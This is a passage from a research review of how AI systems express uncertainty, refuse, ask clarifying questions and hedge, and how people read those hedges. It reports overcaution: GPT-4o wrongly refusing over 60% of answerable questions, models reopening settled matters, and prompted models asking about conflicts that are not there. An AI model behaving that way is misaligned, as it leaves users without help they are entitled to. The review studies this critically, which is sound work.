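GPT-4o, by contrast, refused too often on single passages. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. It also identified the right kind of flaw only 54.1% of the time. Users would have learned little from its refusals about whether a passage was unusable, or why.

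Models that missed fewer refusals usually made more wrongful ones (r = −0.78). This suggests that the models differed more in how cautious they were than in how well they could tell usable passages from unusable ones. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training had more effect. One small open model refused correctly 3.4 times as often after training on people's or models' preferences between pairs of replies as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

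Every answerable passage in the test had a mild flaw, so GPT-4o's 60% refusal rate is not an estimate of how often it would refuse questions about ordinary documents. The test also did not allow for a reply that gave both revenue figures and their sources, which may be more useful in practice than an answer or a refusal. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Whether agents ask in time

An agent that starts with the wrong goal may take dozens of steps before anyone notices. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of a clarification matters. They used 84 task versions whose instructions lacked some piece of information, and supplied it partway through in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. One message specified that the output format was CSV, not JSON. The agents could not ask for the missing information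 themselves.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded for two kinds of work. "Goal" means the instructions didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means they didn't specify which data to use.

| When the agent got the information | Tool use, goal | Tool use, input | Code repair, goal | Code repair, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
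| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but most of that benefit was gone 30% of the way through. In code repair, however, even very late information was much better than none. Gulati and colleagues' general conclusion that clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking therefore fits only some of the tasks. Each figure is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, which probably explains some of the uneven changes from row to row.

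These gains are the most that asking could achieve, because the agent received exactly the information it lacked without having to notice the gap or work out what to ask.

Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask a simulated user questions during office tasks, again with something missing from every request. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. The tool-use results suggest that this is far too late to ask about a goal, though it may be acceptable for a missing input.

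GPT-5.2 asked for clarification 52% of the time, and Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier". But every request was missing something, so that figure doesn't measure how often it asked needlessly. Asking every time may not have been ideal, since some of the gaps were harmless, but Claude and Gemini probably asked too rarely.

GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude but completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that Claude may have asked better questions, but they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much asking questions helped. The office tasks were also so hard that even complete instructions didn't help much.

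### Stops in everyday coding

Anthropic's study also covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarized the study, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

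Anthropic also had Claude sort its own stops by cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Many of these stops have little to do with doubt about what the user meant. For example, an agent without a password has to ask for one even if it understands the task. Contradiction is not among the listed reasons, though some contradictory requests may have been counted as vague.

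Under the decision rule, an AI should ask more often on harder tasks, because there is usually more to misunderstand and more work to lose. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. To find out whether Claude stops and asks at the right times, researchers would need to know what happened on similar tasks when it didn't ask.

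### "Humble AI" in medicine

Doctors often face decisions that are both uncertain and hard to reverse. An MIT-led group has proposed a framework called BODHI ("balanced, open-minded, diagnostic, humble and inquisitive") for AI systems to pause in such cases. Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, published in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*.

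The system pauses when its confidence is higher than the available evidence supports. According to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, the system then flags the mismatch and asks for the tests or patient history that would resolve it, or recommends a specialist.

The researchers tested a version that works through prompts and doesn't change the model. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes two steps. First, the model classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, lists the missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs. Then it adapts its reply to the clinician to its confidence and the complexity of the case. For example, it proceeds and suggests monitoring when its confidence is high and the case is simple, but refers the decision to a human expert when its confidence is low and the case is complex.

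*Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), an earlier concept paper by some of the same researchers, proposes that life-threatening or irreversible decisions should go to a human even when the case looks straightforward. This gives more weight to possible harm and is closer to the decision rule, under which a small chance of error can justify a pause when the harm would be permanent.

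Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, with five runs per model. With BODHI, the share of replies with an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Overall quality scores rose from 2.5% to 19.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from zero to 2.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Communication scores fell by about 12 percentage points for both models.

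The increase in questions is not very surprising, since the framework instructs the model to write them. The model also isn't very selective, as it asks in 97.3% of cases. MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the project's own web page, says that models should nearly always ask in these cases, which may be true of cases chosen for their difficulty. But this leaves open how often the system would interrupt a doctor over a routine case.

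Both models were also weak at this benchmark. OpenAI reports a score of 46.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 without such a framework, so a stronger model might gain less. In July 2026, co-author Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that the researchers had tested BODHI only on written cases, not with working clinicians. They plan to introduce it to clinicians in a Massachusetts hospital system.

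### Needless questions and refusals

Some users already find models too hesitant. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, complains that they reopen matters the user has settled. If a physician says that a biopsy confirmed a skin cancer, it is useful to discuss treatment and prognosis next, but a model may keep returning to whether the diagnosis is certain. Larson suspects that training for caution causes this. He doesn't object to doubt when there is a specific reason to question the diagnosis.

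Larson gives no measurements, but the available ones suggest that models rarely ask needless questions without special prompting. The four models that He and colleagues tested never asked about a nonexistent conflict until a prompt told them to check for conflicts. In RPCBench, models reported a flaw in only 0.55% of sound requests. But both tests used single requests, and Larson's complaint concerns longer conversations, which contain more settled points that a model could question again.

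*CONTRA* (2026) points out that coding agents sometimes ask questions that the requirements or the user's earlier replies have already answered. Its method aims to keep only questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. It balanced finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones better than the methods it was compared with, across agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

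Needless questions waste the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied software tasks with incomplete instructions, notes that they also add irrelevant information to the material the agent works from, which can cancel out the benefit of the useful answers. *SWE-Clar* (2026) instructs its agents to inspect the existing code before asking, to keep each message to one decision where possible, and to avoid opening with a general questionnaire.

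Larson's complaint applies more strongly to models instructed to look for problems. With the checking prompt from He and colleagues, the four models produced questions about nonexistent conflicts in 22% to 53% of sound requests.

The decision rule can be used to estimate roughly when such a prompt is worth using. Suppose a question takes 2 minutes, a wrong guess wastes 20, and a model that ignores a conflict guesses wrong half the time. In 1,000 requests, 100 of them with conflicts, the checking prompt would make GPT-4o ask roughly 455 more questions, which would take 910 minutes. It would also catch about 95 more conflicts, which would save 950 minutes, for a net saving of only about 40 minutes.

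If only 50 of the 1,000 requests contained conflicts, the same prompt would waste about 380 minutes overall. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised fewer false alarms, it would waste about 90 minutes if 50 requests contained conflicts but save about 260 minutes if 100 did. A developer who knows roughly how often users' requests contain conflicts can make the same calculation before adding such a prompt, and can limit the check to actions where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

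## What readers take a hedged answer to mean

Readers believe an answer less when it opens with "I'm not sure". Hedges that match a model's internal confidence help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but people attach very different probabilities to the same hedging word. They also believe longer or friendlier replies more, whether or not those replies are right.

### Explanations without hedges

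Steyvers and colleagues measured what people infer from a model's wording alone. They gave 301 American adults 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The participants could not see the model's internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

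The first 122 participants saw the models' default explanations. They overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers in particular and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75, but the estimates of people who read its explanations had one of 0.59, not far above chance.

Most participants could not rely on their own knowledge to judge the answers. Those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at it.

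### Hedges that match internal confidence

The other 179 participants saw explanations in nine styles. The researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and paired each phrase with a long explanation, a short one or none. They assigned the styles regardless of the model's internal confidence, so the same answer might appear with "sure" for one participant and "not sure" for another. For all three models, people's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure".

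Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if the wording had matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" ratings only where confidence was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" ratings between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" ratings above that. They discarded the rest, which must have been about two thirds. UC Irvine (2025), the lead researcher's university, says the wording was linked to the model's confidence during the experiment, but the researchers made this link only afterwards.

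| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers, default | ECE, readers, matched | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers, default | AUROC, readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' ECE and the model's. It fell from 0.16 to 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.14 to 0.07 for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini it was already small, and with matched wording the readers were better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap, the same comparison for AUROC, shrank by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and a half for GPT-4o mini.

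These improvements are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, which is still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results to the main one.

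The hedges also came with reasons for doubt. One explanation began "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" and ended with the claim that the correct answer was D. A reader would have reason to doubt A even without the opening hedge, so a hedge alone could have a smaller effect.

All three models are old by late 2026, and current ones may explain themselves quite differently. But the main finding is about how people read, and there is no obvious reason they would interpret "I am not sure" differently when it comes from a newer model. Their general expectations of chatbots may have changed more.

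Matched wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. It helped them recognize doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them.

People were also more confident in GPT-3.5's answers when the explanations were long than when they were short, and least confident when there was no explanation. The long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the replies with no explanation 9. But longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A model that explains its doubts at length may therefore partly cancel the effect of expressing them.

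### Confidence labels and sources beneath the answer

Chatbots can also show confidence outside the text of the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at 500 mg twice a day when the correct dose was 100 mg.

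Beneath the answer, people saw one of the following:

- nothing
- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a confidence of 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons, with wording in the answer such as "Plant experts agree"

The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. People then rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again. The table gives some of the differences as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

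| Comparison | Rating | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| High against low confidence | Accuracy, before the reveal | about 0.16 |
| Right against wrong answer | Accuracy, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Confidence label against percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.13 |
| Source icons against percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Gardening against medical answer | Trust, before the reveal | 0.25 |
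| Right against wrong answer | Trust, after the reveal | 1.94 |

On average, people rated the accuracy of answers 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. This small difference was about as large as the difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers, even though the indicators were arbitrary. Even with a low-confidence indicator, the average rating was on the "accurate" side of the scale.

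The format mattered even less. No indicator differed significantly from showing none, in perceived accuracy or in trust. But this comparison combines answers shown with high and low confidence. A good indicator should raise belief in the high-confidence answers and lower it in the low-confidence ones, which would leave the average roughly unchanged, so comparing the two groups is a better test.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between formats disappeared. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. In everyday use, nobody tells people whether the answer is right, so the small effects found before people in the study knew may be more relevant.

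People were more skeptical of the medical answers whatever the confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators worked less well for these answers, but they found no significant difference between topics in how much high or low confidence changed perceived accuracy.

Wording had a much clearer effect in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, probably because their participants judged 40 answers with different levels of certainty and could compare them, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one screenshot. It probably also helped that the hedges opened the answer, where they are harder to overlook than a label underneath. Participants in both experiments had little at stake, so the results may not reflect how closely people read answers about their own medicine.

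### What people think "confidence" means

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what a confidence figure measures. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings within the same interview.

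These readings lead to different behavior. Someone who takes "85% confident" as a probability knows that about one such answer in seven will be wrong, but someone who takes it to mean "checked" may see no reason to look further. Even a perfectly calibrated number would mislead that second reader. We can't tell from eight interviews how common each reading is, but they suggest that a chatbot should explain the number it gives.

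In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Several of the interviewees also wanted sources alongside a confidence rating so they could judge the answer themselves, though some admitted they might not take the time to open them.

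### How likely is "likely"?

Most hedges contain no number, so the reader has to supply one. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example that one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Several earlier reviews found that each person reads such words fairly consistently, although other studies dispute this. Either way, no single set of phrases would suit every reader.

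"Possible" is especially unclear. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The same paper notes that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople interpret words for probability. The average interpretation of "common" ranged from 34% to 71% across studies, and that of "rare" from 7% to 21%. Individual readers would differ more than these averages. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of cases. Laypeople overall took it to mean about 10%, which is at least a hundred times too high.

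Models agree with the average person about many of these words, but not all. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but their average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% for people. People tend to split between reading "possible" as near zero and reading it as near 50%.

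The models also gave somewhat higher probabilities than people did for words such as "unlikely" and "improbable". If they use these words the way they interpret them, people will tend to read a model's "unlikely" as a lower probability than the model's own estimate. The average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100% if the words were exact opposites, but they add up to only 85% for people and almost 96% for the models.

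A reader's success therefore depends on both how she interprets a word and how the model uses it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied both in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They collected human values for 115 phrases from earlier studies, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to hedge, replaced each hedge with its human value, and tested whether those values separated right answers from wrong ones.

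Taking hedging words in their average sense separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was below 0.5, so a reader who interpreted the words this way would have tended to trust wrong answers more than right ones. Duan and colleagues got better results by learning a separate set of values for the words for each model, based on its right and wrong answers. A developer could use those values, but a user reading "probably" can't see them.

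### Words or percentages

The obvious remedy for an ambiguous hedge is to give the number. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports that used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The US intelligence community has an official range for each phrase, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely". People gave the range they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured how far it overlapped with the official one. If someone answers 1–15% for "very unlikely", the overlap is 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together.

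The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Putting the range in a separate table, or in a box that appeared when people moved the mouse over the phrase, helped much less. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, people clicked on a link to such a table only one time in eight. People will probably also rarely click a chatbot's "learn more" button to see its confidence score.

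People who saw the range in brackets could simply have copied it, so 66% is lower than one might expect. Some may have thought the writers meant something other than what they wrote. The order of word and number may also matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research by Jenkins and colleagues in which people gave more weight to whichever came first. People tended towards extreme outcomes when they read "unlikely (20% chance)", much as they did with "unlikely" alone, but not when they read "20% chance (unlikely)". A chatbot that uses both should therefore probably put the number first.

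In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most participants said they preferred numerical information, alone or with words. Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees also preferred percentages to labels, though some found a percentage vague unless the chatbot explained where it came from.

Yet percentages received the lowest trust ratings in Warren and colleagues' experiment, possibly because "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence". That would lower the average for percentages even if people trusted answers marked "85%" as much as any others. If so, the lower trust isn't a reason to avoid percentages, because people should be wary of an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

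### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

Research on human advisors suggests that whether a hedge makes an advisor seem incompetent depends on what the hedge is about. This is relevant to developers who might worry that any hedge will make a chatbot seem incompetent. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports games with the help of advice. The researchers took the advice from betting markets, so it was always good, but they varied how it was phrased. The table draws on the quotations in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and in an academic's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

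| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Lower |
| The Cubs "will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am X% confident that" the Cubs will win | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance" that the Cubs will win | Higher |
| The teams will score "between 197 and 217 points" | No lower |

People gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were unsure, but not to those who said the game's outcome was uncertain. When participants had to choose between an advisor who just named the winner and one who gave an approximate chance, about 83% chose the one who gave the chance. People also disliked "probably", even though it describes the game, perhaps because it sounds evasive next to a precise percentage.

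*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) extended this to 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In ten of the studies, the advice came from a statistical model. Some people saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people followed the forecast at least slightly more often when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant.

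Gaertig and Simmons summarize other research on the "confidence heuristic", the assumption that people who sound sure know more. In those experiments, people preferred overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones, at least when they could not easily find out who had been right. The title of a 2024 paper, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*, suggests a similar difference between talking about oneself and talking about the facts.

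The advantage of sounding sure can disappear when the speaker turns out to be wrong. Sah and colleagues (2013) describe experiments with imaginary eyewitnesses in which an error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to a hesitant one's. Warren and colleagues found a similar but much weaker effect, with trust falling slightly more after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones (*d* = 0.11). Some of that difference is to be expected if the high-confidence indicators had raised trust to begin with.

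These findings fit together fairly well. People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge until they learn otherwise, and they don't mind hearing that an event is hard to predict. Chatbot users often learn much later, or never, whether an answer was right, which gives an overconfident chatbot an advantage. How trust changes when people do get feedback over many answers is a separate question.

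But the sports studies may make uncertainty look more acceptable than it would be in a chatbot's answers. Nobody can know who will win tonight's game, so a 57% chance can be the best available forecast. The capital of Australia is a settled fact, so giving a 57% chance that it is Canberra shows a gap in the chatbot's knowledge. Readers might penalize that answer as they penalize "I am not sure". A hedge can still be worth including even if it makes a chatbot look less competent, because first-person hedges may stop people from accepting wrong answers.

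### Friendly chatbots

The way a chatbot talks can raise people's trust in it even when everything it tells them is false. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar report a preregistered experiment at Penn State. The 477 participants were told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and received false information, in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. One of the claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

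People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even though a conversational style is no evidence that, for example, ginger cures cancer. Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions.

The experiment also tested warnings and checks. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a button to check it, some could choose to, and the rest had neither a warning nor a check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and that nearly half did so when they had the option. The icon, which resembles the general warnings that many chatbots display under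 every answer, did not lower trust on its own. Those who chose to click may have been more skeptical already.

All the information in the experiment was false, so the lower trust after checking was an improvement. The design can't show whether people would have still trusted true information after checking it, or whether a specific hedge would have offset the friendly tone. Yazan (2026) found that when people could use both a chatbot and a web search, a warm style made them agree with the chatbot more when it was wrong. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

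## Whether hedged answers lead to better decisions

Hedges improve people's decisions when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Hedges placed at random, or based on a weak signal of error, mostly make people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, which helps only if the system is often wrong. Judging the AI's answers more accurately still doesn't guarantee a better decision, because people may recognize a doubtful answer without knowing the right one, as in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

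### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any resource, including a web search. Most also saw answers, with links, attributed to a fictional "AI system A". The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

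One group saw AI answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

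| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
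| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the answers, confidence in them and willingness to use the system, and significantly raised people's accuracy. Impersonal hedges shifted agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same directions, but not significantly.

In this experiment, hedges with first-person wording improved people's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. Some later researchers, including Poelitz and colleagues, wrote that the hedges did not improve accuracy. The mistake may come from a second comparison, within the first-person group, where people were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with an unhedged one, which was not a significant difference.

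The hedges seem to have made people warier of the unhedged answers too. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw only plain answers. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it would explain why the difference between the groups was larger than the difference between hedged and unhedged answers.

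Random hedges could help here because the AI was wrong half the time. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. On these figures, random first-person hedging has no net effect on accuracy when the AI is right about 74% of the time, and lowers accuracy when the AI is right more often than that. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that adding "I'm not sure" at random to an accurate system's answers would make its users less accurate.

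Much of the benefit probably came from people checking the answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of questions when the answer was hedged and 23.0% when it wasn't. People with no AI nearly always searched, and they were both the fastest group and the most accurate. On the questions the AI answered wrongly, they got 64.7% right, about twice the share in the plain-answer group.

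The two kinds of hedge also led people to explain the doubt differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. This fits the sports studies, where people gave lower ratings to advisors who sounded unsure of themselves. A lower rating is the right response to a medical search system that is wrong half the time. A company that chose its wording by how willing people were to use the product would have picked the impersonal hedges, which did not reliably improve accuracy.

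### A puzzle with a hidden board

Random hedges can't show how much well-placed ones would help. The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues comes closer to measuring this because it includes hedges that appear only on errors. A human "Helper" sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells an AI "Worker" which pieces to place. The Worker chooses from 24 pieces, many of them alike. In the games the researchers used, the Helper could not see the Worker's pieces or its board. If the Helper asks for "the pink spiral" and the Worker has both a clockwise and a counterclockwise one, the Worker has to guess or ask.

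Poelitz and colleagues first looked for a signal that could tell the Worker when to hedge. They took 554 placements by GPT-4.1, of which 53.4% were correct, and compared three estimates of the model's confidence in the piece it had placed. The first was the raw probability of the token for the piece's number. The second was the same probability after temperature scaling, which divides each piece's score *s* by a constant *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

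$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

A large *T* brings the probabilities closer together. If one piece scores 5 points more than another, it is about 148 times as likely at *T* = 1, but only 1.35 times as likely at *T* = 16.5, the value that fitted the data best. For the third estimate, the researchers used a separate query to ask the model to distribute probability across all 24 pieces.

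| Signal | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 97.3% | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Token probability after scaling | 53.1% | 0.623 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Belief stated in a separate query | 54.7% | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |

Scaling removed most of the miscalibration but did not improve discrimination. The three AUROCs are all low and do not differ significantly. The stated belief is more practical because it also works for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in this study.

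GPT-4.1's stated belief became much less certain when instructions were vaguer, but only slightly less certain when the board had more look-alike pieces. The researchers made the Helper's instructions vaguer in steps, from a full description with the piece's number to "Place the next piece." With each step, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 21 points and the entropy of its belief rose by 0.31 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When they instead kept the instruction the same and added look-alike pieces, accuracy fell by about 12 points per step, but entropy rose by only 0.05 nats.

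When the look-alikes appeared, the model's top choice changed on 38% of turns, and in 79% of those cases the new choice was from the look-alike family. Its confidence was then almost as high in the wrong piece as it had been in the right one, not divided among the look-alikes. A rule that hedges when entropy is high will therefore catch few errors of this kind.

The models also rarely asked for clarification. With the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the newer GPT-5.5 on only 6.2%. GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the turns where the Worker in the original game had picked the wrong piece, and on 11.1% of those where it had picked the right one. Its questions were therefore somewhat well aimed, at least at turns that another model had found hard. When the researchers described the pieces in text, GPT-5 asked more often, on 23.8% of instructions, but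 it no longer asked significantly more on the difficult turns than on the others.

### How people responded to five kinds of message

For the human half of the study, 210 adults in the United Kingdom read recorded games up to one of the Worker's moves and took the Helper's part. They rated how likely the move was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask the Worker to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

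- the Worker's original message, such as a note that it had placed the piece
- the original message plus a precise description of the piece it had placed
- the description plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones
- the description plus the same hedge wherever the entropy of the model's stated belief exceeded 1.34 nats
- the original message plus a view of the board

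The researchers could place the hedges in the third version only because they knew which moves were wrong, whereas a developer could build the fourth version in practice.

The moves came from early in the games, when mistakes were common, and only 36% of the moves were right. The table applies the acceptance rates to 100 moves, 64 wrong and 36 right.

| Version | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
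|---|---|---|
| Original message | 50 | 28 |
| Description | 37 | 28 |
| Description, hedges on errors | 23 | 27 |
| Description, hedges by the model's own uncertainty | 32 | 22 |
| Original message, visible board | 19 | 23 |

With the original messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they could not tell them apart. Adding the description prevented 13 of the 50 errors, a significant drop, without making people reject more right moves. The Helper knew which piece she had asked for, so she could compare it with a precise description. The Worker did not sound any less confident. This is probably the most useful result for developers, because adding a description requires no estimate of uncertainty.

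Hedging on errors cut the number of wrong moves people accepted from 37 to 23, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.049), and had little effect on their acceptance of right moves. Decision quality did not differ significantly, on any measure, between people who read these hedged messages and people who could see the board.

When the model's own uncertainty determined where hedges went, people accepted 32 wrong moves and 22 right ones, compared with 37 wrong and 28 right with the description alone. Neither difference was significant. When the hedges were placed on errors instead, people accepted right moves 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was only 10 points with hedges based on the model's uncertainty, a significant difference. People also accepted fewer wrong moves when the hedges were on errors, 23 compared with 32. That difference remained significant after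 a correction for the comparisons on that measure, but not after a stricter correction for all the measures together.

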